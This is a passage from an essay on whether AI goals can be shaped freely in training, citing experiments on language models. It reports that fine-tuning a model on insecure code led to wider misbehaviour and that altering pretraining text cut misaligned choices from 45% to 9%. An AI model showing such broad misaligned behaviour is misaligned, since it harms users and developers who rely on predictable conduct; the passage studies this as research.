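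The experiments are a more serious problem for the design claim when it is applied to today's language models. A developer who wants to change one behaviour may change many others, as happened with the insecure code, and the result can depend on what the model has read. But how much else changes depends on the method. DeepSeek-R1 kept its calibration through its training, and changing the stated purpose of the insecure code prevented the wider misbehaviour.

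These experiments also bear on whether intelligence favours some goals. Pretraining gives language models a tendency towards some kinds of behaviour, so a developer doesn't start from a neutral predictor. However, Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% by altering about 1% of the pretraining text, with little change in ability. At least in these models, the tendency depended much more on the training text than on ability.
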